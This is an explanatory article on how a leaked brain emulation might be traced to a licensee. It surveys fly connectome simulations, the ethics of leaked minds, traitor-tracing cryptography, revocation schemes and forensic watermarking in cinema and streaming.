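# Tracing who leaked a brain emulation: traitor tracing, forensic watermarks and their limits

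## What a leaked brain emulation is and what tracing is meant to do

A brain emulation is a program that reproduces a particular brain's components and their causal dynamics closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has made one of a human brain. If somebody does, it will be a computer file, and whoever holds it (the provider) may want to give copies to several laboratories, hospitals or companies (the licensees). One of those copies may later leak. Film studios and pay-television companies already face this problem, and they give each customer a slightly different version so that they can match a leaked copy to the customer who received it. The hidden difference is called a mark, or forensic watermark. Traitor tracing is the branch of cryptography that applies the same idea to decryption keys.

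There is no direct evidence on whether any of this would work on an emulated mind, because no human mind has been emulated and there is no known case of a marked emulation. The existing evidence comes from film and television, the weights of artificial neural networks, cryptographic theory and simulations of fly brains.

### What the file would hold

The philosopher Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) describes the method as scanning one brain in detail and building a software model of its physiology so faithful that, when it runs, it has essentially the same internal causal structure as the original. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it does so by implementing the same internal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail.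 The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

To do that, the file must record which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. Neuroscientists call this wiring the connectome. The file must also contain the emulation's parameters, which are the strength of each connection and the settings for each neuron, such as the threshold at which it fires and how quickly it responds. Finally, it must contain the current state, meaning what every neuron was doing when the file was saved. A thought in progress would be in the state. On the usual view in neuroscience, long-term memories lie mostly in the connections and their strengths, so some of the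 numbers a provider might alter to embed a hidden mark also store the person's memories.

A human brain emulation would be a big file. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate on the website accompanying their report that a mouse-scale simulation would need 1 to 2 terabytes of working memory and a human-scale one 1 to 3 petabytes. If the saved file is about as large, copying a human emulation over a 10-gigabit connection would take between nine days and four weeks, which a careful provider might notice. The connection graph of a fruit fly takes up only 1.1 gigabytes and fits on a phone.

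### Where the field stands

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Complete synapse-level connectomes exist only for small animals, chiefly a roundworm with about 300 neurons and the fruit fly. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest human piece is 0.00007% of a brain, and people have fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Mapping cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, but even at $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Recording is further behind than mapping. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution, and without such recordings modellers have to guess at much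 of what the neurons do.

The fruit fly is the nearest thing to a test case. In September 2026 an international consortium published the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including both brain and nerve cord. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains 166,691 neurons. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from MRC LMB, one of the laboratories that led the work. HHMI Janelia's *Release notes* (2026) date the first public version of the data to October 2025 and version 1.0 to June 2026, but the data attracted wide attention only with the journal paper and Google's publicity.

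Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that within days software engineers had hooked the connectome up to Doom and Super Mario 64. In a post that Gizmodo reproduced, Alex Wormuth, who built a Doom version, explained how each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons and how damage in the game stimulates two dopamine cells "as reinforcement". In living flies those cells help to carry the punishment signal from which a fly learns what to avoid, so damage in the game also, in a thin sense, hurt the fly. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) documents a home-built simulation of all 166,700 neurons and their 25.6 million connections that needs only a consumer graphics card to run at 1.46 times real time.

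None of these people had uploaded a fly. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explained why in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). A connectome records how many synapses join two neurons, but not how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes, or the electrical properties of either neuron. Most hobbyists filled the gap with a recipe that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. It gives every neuron the same threshold, time constant and delay, and sets the strength of each connection to its synapse count times a single constant, which the researchers tuned by trial and error. This works better than one might expect, and reproduces some of the circuitry for feeding and grooming. But most of what would make the file an emulation is still missing, replaced by the same guessed values for all 166,000 neurons.

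His other reason is that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find do not close the loop from sensation to movement. The fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber was overtrained on one song and makes little use of what it sees. Other projects train a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program plays the game. According to the notes to *FlyJack*, a blackjack game with a simulated fly brain from an earlier connectome, the synapse weights never change, so that fly cannot remember a hand.

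Companies have made bolder claims than hobbyists. Earlier in 2026, the startup Eon Systems released a video showing a virtual fly foraging for banana on the left and, on the right, a flickering cloud of dots in the shape of a fly brain, captioned "simultaneous brain emulation". A rebuttal, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, soon followed. The dispute is partly about what counts as an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues require, at a minimum, nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a diversity of cell types, neurons modelled at least as single points, and the timescale of real spikes. The fly simulations meet most of these criteria but fall short on cell types, because every neuron has the same settings. Even meeting all the criteria would not make a model faithful. Faithfulness has to be measured separately against a living animal, and nobody has the full set of recordings needed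 to do that.

### Why a leaked mind differs from a leaked film

If an emulation can feel, each run of a leaked copy may put someone through whatever the user decides to try. A leaked film, by contrast, costs its owner money but does not harm the actors, however often people watch it. Given this uncertainty about emulations, Sandberg advises in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* assuming that emulated animals may be as sentient as real ones and sparing them pain, with virtual painkillers if necessary. He considers a suffering human emulation as bad as a suffering human.

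His 2014 paper also anticipated leaks, listing "undetectable violations such as illicit copying" among the ways others can wrong an emulation. Chomanski (2022) takes this passage as a starting point in *Sims and Vulnerability*. Copying leaves the original unchanged, so the emulation cannot tell that it happened. Chomanski borrows a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, under which B is vulnerable to A if B needs something to flourish, B can get it only from A, and A is free to withhold it. On this account, B becomes less vulnerable as more independent people could meet that need. A leak increases the number of people who hold the file but doesn't make the copies less vulnerable, because each running copy depends on whoever controls its machine, and someone holding another copy cannot help it.

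Nobody can recall leaked copies. The same is true of films, but a film tends to earn most of its money early, so the harm from piracy tapers off. A leaked emulation started thirty years later is still the same mind, with the same capacity for suffering. Deletion is a doubtful remedy too, because a pirated copy that has run for a year has a year of memories that no other copy shares. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a summary of Sandberg's paper, lists as open questions when it is appropriate to "kill" an emulation and what it means to do so while other versions keep running.

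All this assumes that emulations can feel, which is disputed. Chomanski cites the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who argues that consciousness may depend on the brain's own hardware in ways that a neuron-level program would not capture. If it does, a leaked human emulation cannot suffer, but the leak is still an extreme privacy breach worth tracing, because the file holds whatever the original person remembers. The case is much weaker for the fly. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, Webb (2026) describes a nagging sense that the September games were wrong, but thinks the fly connectome is unlikely to be sentient.

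Secrecy is not obviously the right policy for the field as a whole, either. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, tentatively favour open research and open-source code, provided people can keep the computers that run emulations secure. But their argument is about the technology, and a provider can publish scanner designs and simulation software without publishing anybody's mind.

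### The tracing chain

Tracing takes five steps. The provider gives each licensee a copy with a different mark and records who received which. Someone finds a leaked copy. An examiner reads its mark, often by comparing the copy with the provider's unmarked original (the reference copy). The provider names the licensee who received that mark. Somebody then imposes a consequence, such as a cancelled licence, a lawsuit or a prosecution.

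A leak is punished only if every step of tracing succeeds, so the success rates multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider finds half of all leaks, reads the mark in 80% of those, names the right licensee in 90% of the readings and secures a penalty in half of those cases. Then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 18%, of leaks are punished, and a mark that could always be read would raise that only to 22.5%. Finding leaks may well be the most worrying step. Film pirates offer their copies in public, where studios can see them, but someone who wants a stolen emulation for private experiments has no reason to advertise it.

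The identifying bits in a mark are its payload. With *n* bits a provider can tell 2ⁿ licensees apart, so five bits are enough for 32 laboratories as long as nobody tampers. Licensees can tamper by collusion, which means comparing their copies, finding where they differ and mixing them. A provider who expects this needs a collusion-resistant code, a set of longer payloads chosen so that a mixed copy can still be traced to at least one of the licensees who mixed it. Any such method also has a false accusation rate, the probability that it identifies a licensee whose copy played no part in the leak.

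Tracing does not prevent copying. To do that, a provider can encrypt the file, require special hardware, or keep the emulation on its own machines and let licensees send in experiments. Tracing is used after those measures have failed, and it protects an emulation only to the extent that the risk of being caught deters people. It also differs from an ownership mark, which is the same in every copy and so can show whose emulation leaked but not who leaked it.

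The fly connectome has no licensees to trace. HHMI Janelia's *Download the dataset* offers everyone the same files under a Creative Commons licence that requires only credit, so strictly there is nothing to leak. Open data also makes it harder to mark copies of a private emulation later built on it, because any licensee can compare their copy with the published wiring and find the connections that the provider has altered.

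### Where an identifier can sit

One place to put the identifier is the decryption key. The provider encrypts a single emulation file and gives each licensee a different key that opens it. Every licensee then runs an identical mind, so the question of tampering with it doesn't arise. But if a licensee decrypts the file and passes on the contents, they contain nothing to trace, because only the key carries the identifier.

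A mark can also be hidden in the layout of the file. The fly's 25.6 million connections can be listed in any order without changing how the simulation behaves, apart perhaps from tiny rounding differences. The order can encode about 590 million bits, far more than any payload needs, but anyone who sorts the table erases the mark.

A provider can also put the mark in the parameters, for example by raising or lowering several thousand connection strengths by a fraction of a percent, in a different pattern for each licensee. Someone with a single copy cannot easily tell which values were changed. But the copies are then slightly different brains, and experiments are needed to find out how much an emulation can be changed before it behaves differently.

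Finally, the identifier can be a behaviour. The provider trains or edits each copy to react in its own way to a secret stimulus. For example, one licensee's fly might lift its left foreleg in response to a blend of odours that no fly ever encounters. In a human emulation, the equivalent would be a planted reflex or a false memory, and it is hard to see how a provider could justify doing that to a person just to keep track of copies. The advantage of a behavioural mark is that an examiner can read it from the running program's responses alone. This is called black-box reading, while white-box reading requires the file itself. If the thief keeps the file on a private server and sells access to the emulation, a mark in the layout is useless, and a mark in the parameters helps only if it affects what the emulation does.

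## Tracing leaked decryption keys

A pay-television company sends the same encrypted signal to every home, and each paying customer has a decoder, usually a box with a smartcard, that holds the keys that decrypt it. A customer who reads the keys out of the card can build decoders for strangers. *Low Bandwidth Dynamic Traitor Tracing Schemes* describes smartcards as tamper-resistant but not tamper-proof. Since every home receives the same signal, the picture doesn't show whose card a pirate copied.

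In *Tracing Traitors*, Chor, Fiat and Naor (1994) proposed giving every customer a different set of keys, but each set opens the same broadcast. The keys inside a pirate decoder then identify a customer who supplied them. The provider of an emulation could do the same with its licensees.

### How a set of keys points to a customer

*A Survey on Traitor Tracing Schemes* (Chen, 2000) describes a simple version that works if only one customer leaks. Eight customers are numbered 0 to 7 in three-digit binary, so customer 5 is 101. The broadcaster makes a pair of keys for each digit: A0 and A1 for the first, B0 and B1 for the second, C0 and C1 for the third. Each customer gets the key from each pair that matches their digit.

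| Customer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | A0 | A0 | A0 | A0 | A1 | A1 | A1 | A1 |
| Second digit | B0 | B0 | B1 | B1 | B0 | B0 | B1 | B1 |
| Third digit | C0 | C1 | C0 | C1 | C0 | C1 | C0 | C1 |

The broadcaster encrypts the programme with a random session key, which it changes often. Suppose the key is 1011 (a real one would have 128 bits or more). The broadcaster splits it into three shares, such as 0110, 1100 and 0001, which give 1011 when combined by exclusive-or. This operation yields 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones. The broadcaster then encrypts the first share twice, once with A0 and once with A1, and does the same to the second share with the B keys and the third with the C keys. It sends these six encrypted shares with the programme as a header.

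Customer 5 opens the first share with A1, the second with B0 and the third with C1, combines them into the session key, 1011, and watches the programme. Customer 2 gets the same session key using A0, B1 and C0. If the police seize a decoder containing A1, B0 and C1, its keys came from customer 5, because nobody else has that combination. A million customers would need only 20 pairs of keys, and the header would hold 40 encrypted shares.

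Two customers acting together can defeat this. Customers 5 and 2 have opposite keys in every pair, so between them they hold all six. They could build a decoder with A1, B1 and C1, and the broadcaster would accuse customer 7.

Offering more than two keys at each position solves this problem. Chen gives an example with nine customers and twelve keys in four groups of three. Each customer gets one key from each group, and any two customers share exactly one key. Suppose customers 2 and 3 build a decoder that contains key 2 from the first group, key 1 from the second, key 0 from the third and key 1 from the fourth. The broadcaster counts how many of those keys each customer holds.

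| Customer | Keys held, by group | Keys in common with the decoder (2, 1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 (leaker) | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 3 (leaker) | 2, 2, 0, 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 0, 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 2, 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2, 0, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 0, 2, 1, 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 0, 1, 2, 1 | 2 |

Customer 3 has the highest count, and one of the leakers always will. The two leakers hold different keys in three of the groups, so one of them must have supplied at least two of those three. The key they share brings that leaker's count to at least three. An innocent customer has only one key in common with each leaker and so can match at most two. But the count does not expose customer 2, the other leaker, who has the same score as the innocent customers 5 and 9. Tracing schemes generally guarantee only that at least one colluder will be found, and they cannot identify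 someone who contributed money but no keys.

Protecting against larger groups of leakers quickly increases the number of keys and the size of the header. In the general version that Chen analyses, stopping groups of up to *k* leakers among *n* customers takes 4*k*(*k* + 1) log₂ *n* keys per customer and a header of 8*k*³(*k* + 1) log₂ *n* encrypted shares. With 32 laboratories and groups of up to three, each laboratory needs 240 keys and the header contains 4,320 encrypted shares, compared with 32 encrypted copies of the session key if it were encrypted separately for each laboratory.

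### Testing a decoder without opening it

The discussion so far assumes that the examiner can read the keys inside the decoder, but a competent pirate will hide them. The examiner can instead feed the decoder headers in which some of the encrypted shares are junk and see when it stops working. Chen points out that a decoder with two keys for the same share can decrypt it with both and detect the test if the results differ. It can then fail on purpose to mislead the examiner.

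*Fully Collusion Resistant Traitor Tracing with Short Ciphertexts and Private Keys* (Boneh, Sahai and Waters, 2006) defined private linear broadcast encryption, the technique that most later work builds on. The scheme numbers the customers from 1 to *N* and gives the examiner a secret tracing key for making test ciphertexts that only customers numbered *i* and above can read. Everybody can read a test at *i* = 1, which nobody can distinguish from an ordinary broadcast, and nobody can read one at *i* = *N* + 1. The examiner sends the decoder many tests at each value of *i* and records how often it decrypts them.

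Suppose there are eight customers, and a pirate has built a decoder from the keys of customers 3 and 6. The decoder picks one of the two keys at random each time and works on 80% of ordinary broadcasts. It will also succeed on 80% of tests at *i* = 1, 2 and 3. At *i* = 4, customer 3's key stops working and the rate drops to 40%. At *i* = 7, customer 6's key stops working too and the rate drops to zero. The two drops identify customers 3 and 6 as the sources of the keys.

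The success rate falls from 80% to practically zero over eight steps, so at least one step must lose 10 percentage points or more. In general, a decoder that works with probability ε must lose about ε/*N* at some step. Boneh and colleagues flag any measured drop of at least ε/4*N*, which leaves room for sampling error.

A drop between *i* and *i* + 1 incriminates customer *i* because the two tests differ only in whether customer *i* can read them. The encryption is designed so that nobody without customer *i*'s key can tell the tests apart, even if all the other customers pool their keys. A decoder that does measurably better on one test than the other distinguishes them, so whoever built it had that key.

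This also works on a decoder that shuts down when it detects a test. If it holds keys 3 and 6 and shuts down whenever they give different results, it will first shut down at *i* = 4, when key 3 stops working. That shutdown counts as a drop, so it identifies customer 3.

The proof assumes that the decoder does not remember earlier tests. That is reasonable for a leaked program, which the examiner can restart from a saved copy, but less so for a pirate's online service. By the formula in the 2006 paper, tracing also requires about 3.7 million tests for 32 laboratories, a decoder that always works and a standard security level. At 4 milliseconds each, they would take about four hours. Goyal, Koppula and Waters (2019), in *Collusion Resistant Traitor Tracing from Learning with Errors*, found that the 2006 paper's definitions did not exclude a decoder that frames an innocent customer, and corrected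 them.

### Making the header shorter

The simplest way to build such a system is to give each customer a slot in the header that holds the session key encrypted for that customer alone. To make a test for customers 4 and above, the examiner fills the first three slots with junk. The other customers don't notice, because customers never look at each other's slots. This is secure however many customers collude, but the header needs a million slots for a million customers.

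A shorter header forces customers to share slots, so the examiner cannot spoil a slot for one customer without affecting others. Boneh and colleagues solved this by arranging the customers in a square grid. The header has a component for each row and each column, and each customer combines the components for their row and column. A million customers would need 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns.

To cut off everyone before a given position in the grid, the examiner replaces the components of all earlier rows with junk. The row containing that position is harder, because the customers to be cut off share columns with customers in later rows who must still be able to read. The column components therefore have two mathematical layers, and the examiner spoils only one of them in the columns to be cut off. Customers in the position's row need both layers, so those in the spoiled columns can no longer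 read, while customers in later rows need only the intact layer.

The combining step uses a pairing, an operation on elliptic curves that can multiply two hidden numbers together, but only once. This made the square root of *N*, the number of users, look like the natural limit for pairings, and that limit stood for 14 years. *New Techniques for Traitor Tracing* (Zhandry, 2020) reduced all the sizes to the cube root of *N*. *Optimal Traitor Tracing from Pairings* (Zhandry, 2024) then made the sizes of the public key, secret keys and ciphertext independent of *N*. This construction is "non-black box", meaning that it uses the inner workings of its cryptographic components, which often makes a scheme slow in practice.

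Two other approaches had already produced ciphertexts that grow more slowly than the square root of the number of users, *N*. *Traitor Tracing with Constant Size Ciphertext* (Boneh and Naor, 2008) used collusion-resistant codes to make ciphertext size independent of *N*, but each user's private key grows with the square of the number of colluders. Goyal, Koppula and Waters built a scheme on lattices, first presented in 2018, whose ciphertexts grow only as a power of log *N*. Its security rests on the difficulty of solving large systems of linear equations that contain small random errors.

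| Scheme | How the ciphertext grows | Scale for a million users, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| A separate slot for each user | *N* | 1,000,000 |
| Boneh and colleagues, 2006 | √*N* | 1,000 |
| Boneh and Naor, 2008 | constant | 1 |
| Goyal and colleagues, 2018 | a power of log *N* | a power of 20 |
| Zhandry, 2020 | ∛*N* | 100 |
| Zhandry, 2024 | constant | 1 |

The last column shows how the schemes scale, but the constants can be large, so it gives little indication of which scheme has the shortest header in practice.

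Goyal, Snyder and Yadugiri (2026) point out in *Decentralizing Traitor Tracing* that in the usual design one authority creates all the keys and can therefore read everything. They divide the set-up among several authorities. Branco, Lai and colleagues (2025) remove the trusted authority altogether in *Traitor Tracing Without Trusted Authority from Registered Functional Encryption*. Their prototype for 1,024 users encrypts in about 50 milliseconds and decrypts in about 4. Avoiding a single authority could matter for an emulation if the person emulated does not want any one institution to be able to open the file.

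Research on shortening headers, on the other hand, hardly matters here. With 32 laboratories, a header with a slot for each might take up a few kilobytes, while the file itself is perhaps a petabyte. This simplest scheme has full collusion resistance and needs only ordinary encryption, so a provider with a few dozen licensees has little reason to use a more complex one.

### Decoders that work only some of the time

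Pay-TV companies can also save space by not tracing unreliable decoders. In 1998, Naor and Pinkas observed in *Threshold Traitor Tracing* that if a broadcaster encrypts each minute of a programme separately, a decoder that works 90% of the time will lose one minute in ten, and few people will pay for that. So they designed schemes that trace only decoders whose success rate is above a chosen threshold.

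The keys form a table with many rows, and each customer secretly receives one key from every row. In the most efficient version, the broadcaster picks a row at random for each segment and encrypts the session key under only that row's keys. If the threshold is 75%, a pirate decoder with keys from fewer than three-quarters of the rows will miss more than a quarter of the programme. A decoder with keys from more rows contains enough keys to identify a leaker.

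Naor and Pinkas calculated how many keys different schemes would need for a million customers, up to 1,000 colluders and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false identification. The best earlier scheme that could trace every useful decoder needed a header of 21.27 million encrypted keys, 21 times as many as giving each customer a separate slot. Their threshold scheme needed 4,000 encrypted keys in the header, but each customer had to store 53,000 keys. A compromise needed 64,500 in the header and 10,000 per customer.

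The argument about missing minutes does not apply to an emulation, because a thief needs to decrypt it only once, whereas a television decoder has to keep working. If the provider encrypted the whole file under a single row of the table, a leaker could hand over only that row's key. With the figures above, about 250 customers would share that key.

Zhandry's 2020 paper offers a general way to remove the threshold. The sender splits the message into many random parts, all of which are needed to rebuild it, and encrypts each part separately. Suppose there are 100 parts and the decoder's chances of opening them are independent. A decoder that opens 90% of the parts on average would recover the whole message less than once in 30,000 attempts. One that recovers it even 1% of the time must open more than 95% of the parts on average, which is reliable enough for a threshold scheme to trace. The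 chances may not be independent, and much of Zhandry's proof deals with the case where they aren't.

### Cancelling a traced key

Naor and Pinkas, in *Efficient Trace and Revoke Schemes*, combine tracing leaked keys with disabling them. The broadcaster identifies a customer whose keys are in the pirate decoder, excludes that customer from future broadcasts, and repeats the process until the decoder stops working. The design can also include self-enforcement, where a customer's key contains private information, such as a credit card number, that the customer would not want to share.

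Revocation makes the header harder to shrink, because the sender must be able to shut out any chosen set of users. The best scheme from 2006 had ciphertexts that grew as √*N*. *Broadcast and Trace with N^epsilon Ciphertext Size from Standard Assumptions* (Goyal, Quach and colleagues, 2019) reduced this growth to any positive power of *N*, however small. Zhandry's 2020 paper achieved a constant-size ciphertext, but with keys that grow in proportion to the number of users.

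Blu-ray discs use such a system, AACS. Each licensed player holds a set of device keys, and the header on a disc lets every unrevoked player work out the key to the film. If pirates extract a player's keys, the licensing body can leave that player out of the headers on new discs. *Traitor Tracing in Content Distribution* (Meerwald-Stadler, 2017) judged that revoking device keys had worked "to some extent", but found it unclear whether anyone had used the system's ability to trace content. The same review doubts that real systems need protection against unlimited collusion, because large groups are hard to assemble unnoticed. Assembling a large group unnoticed seems at least as hard among a few dozen laboratories.

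A revoked player can still play old discs. A film studio loses little from this because it has new films to sell. But a laboratory that has lost its licence still has the encrypted emulation and a key that opens it, and may not need anything else. The provider can deny the laboratory later versions, or require the software to fetch a fresh key from a server at every start. Requiring a fresh key helps only if the laboratory has not already saved a decrypted copy.

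### Where key tracing stops working

The case for using key tracing with emulations rests on cryptographic theory and experience with pay-TV. If a laboratory gives away its personal key, the provider can look up who received it. If several laboratories combine their keys in a decoder, the provider can test the decoder as described above. Both methods work only if the leaker passes on something that still contains personal keys.

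The early papers were explicitly limited to leaked decryption keys. Chen excluded customers who pass on the decrypted programme, arguing that a pirate television station would be too expensive and risky to run. Chen also assumed that the session key changed too often for anyone to pass it on. Naor and Pinkas made the same economic argument about pirate stations.

Broadband internet removed both obstacles. In card sharing, a pirate plugs one paid-up smartcard into a server and sends each new session key, which is only a few bytes long, to customers over the internet. The key is the same for every subscriber, so it can't be used to identify the card that produced it. Other pirates re-stream the picture. Either way, the pirate's customers don't receive a decoder with personal keys in it.

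An emulation is more exposed to session-key sharing than television is. A television channel changes its session key every few seconds, whereas a file encrypted once under a single session key can be opened forever by anyone who learns those 16 bytes. The provider could split a petabyte file into a billion one-megabyte blocks and encrypt each with a different session key, but the full list of keys would take up only 16 gigabytes. That fits on a memory stick and can be sent over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 seconds, compared with nine days for the whole file. The recipient would still need the encrypted file, but a provider that trusts its encryption may not guard that file closely.

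A provider with few licensees can close this gap by encrypting each licensee's copy under different session keys. A leaked session key would then open only one laboratory's copy and would identify that laboratory. Television companies send everyone the same signal because they have millions of customers, but a provider with 32 laboratories can encrypt 32 copies. This takes some computing time and either 32 petabytes of storage or a fresh encryption for each delivery.

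Separate copies do not help if the decrypted file leaks. A laboratory that runs the emulation on its own computers has to decrypt it, which puts the connection strengths and neuron settings in the machines' memory, where an insider may be able to copy them. Key tracing also fails against a thief who sells time with the running emulation, because the examiner has no decoder to test.

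## How films and television streams carry a hidden identifier

Someone who films a cinema screen or records a stream on a laptop gets the pictures and sound but no keys. To trace such a copy, the provider has to put the identifier into the pictures or the sound. Film studios have done this for more than twenty years. The statistics are the same whether the marked numbers are pixel brightnesses or the connection strengths in an emulation file.

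### Hiding a pattern and finding it again

A high-definition frame has about two million pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. Suppose a studio picks 10,000 of them and randomly raises or lowers the brightness of each by 1, so that a pixel at 120 becomes 121 or 119. Viewers can't see the difference. Every recipient's copy gets a different random pattern of changes, and the studio keeps a list of the patterns along with its reference copy.

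Ingemar Cox and colleagues published this method in 1997 and called it spread-spectrum watermarking, after a radio technique that spreads a faint signal over many frequencies so that it is hard to notice or jam. They drew the values in their patterns from a bell curve. Kirovski and Malvar marked music with the simpler version, which uses plus and minus values of equal size (*Spread-Spectrum Watermarking of Audio Signals*, 2003).

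When a copy leaks, the examiner subtracts the reference copy from it. If nobody had altered the leaked copy, only the pattern would remain. In practice the pirate has compressed or filtered it, which adds an error to each pixel. The remainder at pixel *i* is therefore

*rᵢ* = *a wᵢ* + *nᵢ*

where *a* is the strength of the mark, *wᵢ* is the pattern's value at that pixel (+1 or −1) and *nᵢ* is the error, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. The examiner multiplies each remainder by the pattern's value at the same pixel and averages the results over all *N* marked pixels. Since *wᵢ* times itself is always 1, the average is

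*c* = *a* + (the average of *nᵢ wᵢ*)

The errors have nothing to do with the pattern, so multiplying by +1 or −1 just shuffles their signs, and they mostly cancel. If they are independent, their average has a standard deviation of σ/√*N*. Dividing *a* by that gives the expected detection score:

*z* = *a*√*N*/σ

The examiner repeats this with every recipient's pattern. Two unrelated patterns also cancel, so an innocent recipient's score is close to zero, usually between −2 and 2.

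In the example, *a* is 1 and *N* is 10,000. If compression has left errors of about 10 brightness levels, the leaker's expected score is 1 × 100/10 = 10, even though the errors are ten times as large as the mark. Suppose the studio accuses only people who score above 6. An innocent recipient would score that high by chance about once in a billion tests, so with a million recipients, about one investigation in a thousand would accuse an innocent person. The leaker would escape about once in 30,000 investigations. A higher threshold protects the innocent better but lets more leakers escape. These probabilities assume that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Kirovski and Malvar make a similar assumption about music and concede that it is arguable.

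Having a reference copy greatly reduces the number of pixels the studio has to mark. Kirovski and Malvar's detector works without one, so the music itself counts as noise. If the studio had no reference copy of the video, σ might be 50 instead of 10, the score would drop to 2, and the studio would have to mark 250,000 pixels to bring it back to 10. Kirovski and Malvar reduce the noise by filtering out large swings in the sound before they compare it with the pattern. This cuts the variance by a factor of almost four, so a detector without the filter would need almost four times as many marked values.

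Their detector also had to stay secret. They warn that anyone who takes apart a player containing a detector can extract the pattern and subtract it from the recording. A studio that traces leaks can keep its detector in-house, as could the provider of an emulation.

Testing a million patterns takes time, so a studio can hide the recipient's number bit by bit. Each bit gets its own group of pixels and its own pattern, and the studio adds the pattern for a 1 or subtracts it for a 0. A positive score then means 1 and a negative score means 0. A 35-bit payload at 10,000 pixels per bit would fit into about a sixth of one frame.

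Real systems rarely mark raw pixels. Compression discards the detail that viewers are least likely to notice, so it would also remove a mark hidden there. *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data*, a patent on the method, therefore puts the mark in the components that matter most to perception, where a pirate can't easily remove it without spoiling the picture. Kirovski and Malvar likewise mark only audio frequencies between 200 hertz and 2 kilohertz, and their detector ignores sounds too quiet to hear.

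Misalignment is a more serious problem than noise. If a pirate shifts the picture sideways by one pixel, the examiner compares every value in the pattern with the wrong pixel, and the score collapses even though the film looks the same. Kirovski and Malvar repeat each value over a block of neighbouring positions and read only the middle of the block, which tolerates fluctuations in speed and pitch of up to 1%. For larger changes, their detector tries 105 combinations of speed and pitch. Each extra attempt adds another chance of a false match. With a million recipients and 105 alignments each, a threshold of 6 could produce a false match in as many as one investigation in ten, and the examiner would have to raise the threshold to about 7 to bring the rate below one in 7,000.

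An examiner with the reference copy can often undo a shift or a crop before looking for the mark. In *Robust Digital Watermarking in Videos Based on Geometric Transformations*, Schaber, Kopf and colleagues (2010) create the mark itself by rotating, shifting or enlarging whole frames by amounts too small to see, and read it by comparing the frames with the original.

### A mark for every showing in a cinema

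All cinemas receive the same encrypted film. A sealed unit in each auditorium, the media block, decrypts it and adds a mark to the picture and sound as they play. Digital Cinema Initiatives (DCI), a consortium of the big Hollywood studios, sets the rules. Version 1.3 of DCI's *Digital Cinema System Specification*, from 2018, requires the mark to carry at least 35 bits, 16 for the time and 19 for the place.

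The time stamp changes every 15 minutes and repeats each year. A leap year has 366 × 24 × 4 = 35,136 quarter-hours, slightly more than the 32,768 values that 15 bits can represent. The 19 bits for the location can identify about 524,000 media blocks. The world has roughly 150,000 cinema screens, according to Cinepedia, so there are plenty of spare numbers for replacement equipment.

Suppose somebody films the screen and puts the recording online. The studio or the supplier of the marking system extracts the payload and finds, say, time stamp 12,345 and place 301,117. If the count starts at midnight on 1 January, the time stamp means 2.15 pm on 8 May in a leap year. Manufacturers must keep a database that links each place number to the serial number of a media block, and the studio can use that serial number to find the auditorium. It can then check the equipment's logs for that afternoon.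 The studio can identify the showing this way, but not the person in the audience who held the camera.

All 35 bits must be present in every five-minute segment, so a two-hour film contains them 24 times. DCI allows the examiner up to 30 minutes of footage for a positive identification. The extra footage helps because camera recordings are noisy. By the formula above, combining six segments raises the score by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. A pirate who posts only a short scene may escape identification.

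These numbers have been stable. *JPEG2000 for Digital Cinema* (Bilgin and Marcellin) gives the same ones for the original 2005 specification. DCI has since released version 1.5.0, but none of the changes highlighted in meeting notes from ISDCF (2026), an industry forum for cinema technology, concern forensic marking.

A distributor can switch off the marking of a film's picture or sound by putting flags in the message that delivers the film's keys. ISDCF's *DCNC and Metadata Registry* lists these flags. A recording without a mark may therefore still have come from an ordinary cinema.

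### Two versions of every segment

Streaming companies commonly mark films with A/B watermarking. They could instead mark the film inside each viewer's device, as some television companies did with set-top boxes, but viewers now watch on phones, laptops and televisions of every make, and a pirate can tamper with a device at home. Making a complete copy for each of a million viewers would be impractical. *DASH-IF Forensic A/B Watermarking* (2023), a specification from the European standards body ETSI, describes the method as follows.

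Streaming services cut films into short segments, which the player requests one after another. In A/B watermarking, the encoder makes two variants of each segment that look the same, A with a mark for 0 and B with a mark for 1. When a viewer starts a film, the service issues a signed token containing a pattern of 0s and 1s for that viewer, account or session. The player sends this token with its requests. A server near the viewer reads the digit at the segment's position in the pattern and returns the matching variant, so a viewer with the pattern 0110 receives A, B, B, A. The player needs no special software, and the service needs to store only two versions of the film for all viewers.

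If the film leaks, the examiner works out whether each segment is an A or a B and looks up the pattern. Twenty segments have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible patterns, so a million viewers require at least 20 segments. At six seconds per segment, the length in an ETSI example, 20 segments take up two minutes of film.

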